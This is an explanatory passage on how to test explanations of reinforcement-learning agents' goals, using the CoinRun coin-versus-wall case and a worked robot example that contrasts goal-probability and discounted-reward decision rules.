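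An explanation can fail a test and still be right about the original situation. The CoinRun agent may have responded to the coin and the wall together in training, and moving the coin shows only which cue it follows when the two conflict. An agent may also have the reported goal but lack the skill to reach it in the new place. Wandering suggests a lack of skill, while running straight to the wrong place suggests another goal.

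The test can also show whether a robot compares goal probabilities at all. With a high battery, fetching the key opens the door 85.5% of the time, and forcing the door works 40% of the time. Suppose an engineer weakens the door in stages and tells the robot how likely force is to work. A robot that compares goal probabilities should start forcing the door when that chance passes 85.5%. A robot that compares discounted rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9, should switch at about 50% if fetching the key takes five steps longer, because the delay multiplies the value of fetching by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With the original door, both robots fetch the key, so "77% against 36%" fits them equally well. When force works 70% of the time, only the robot that compares goal probabilities will still fetch the key.
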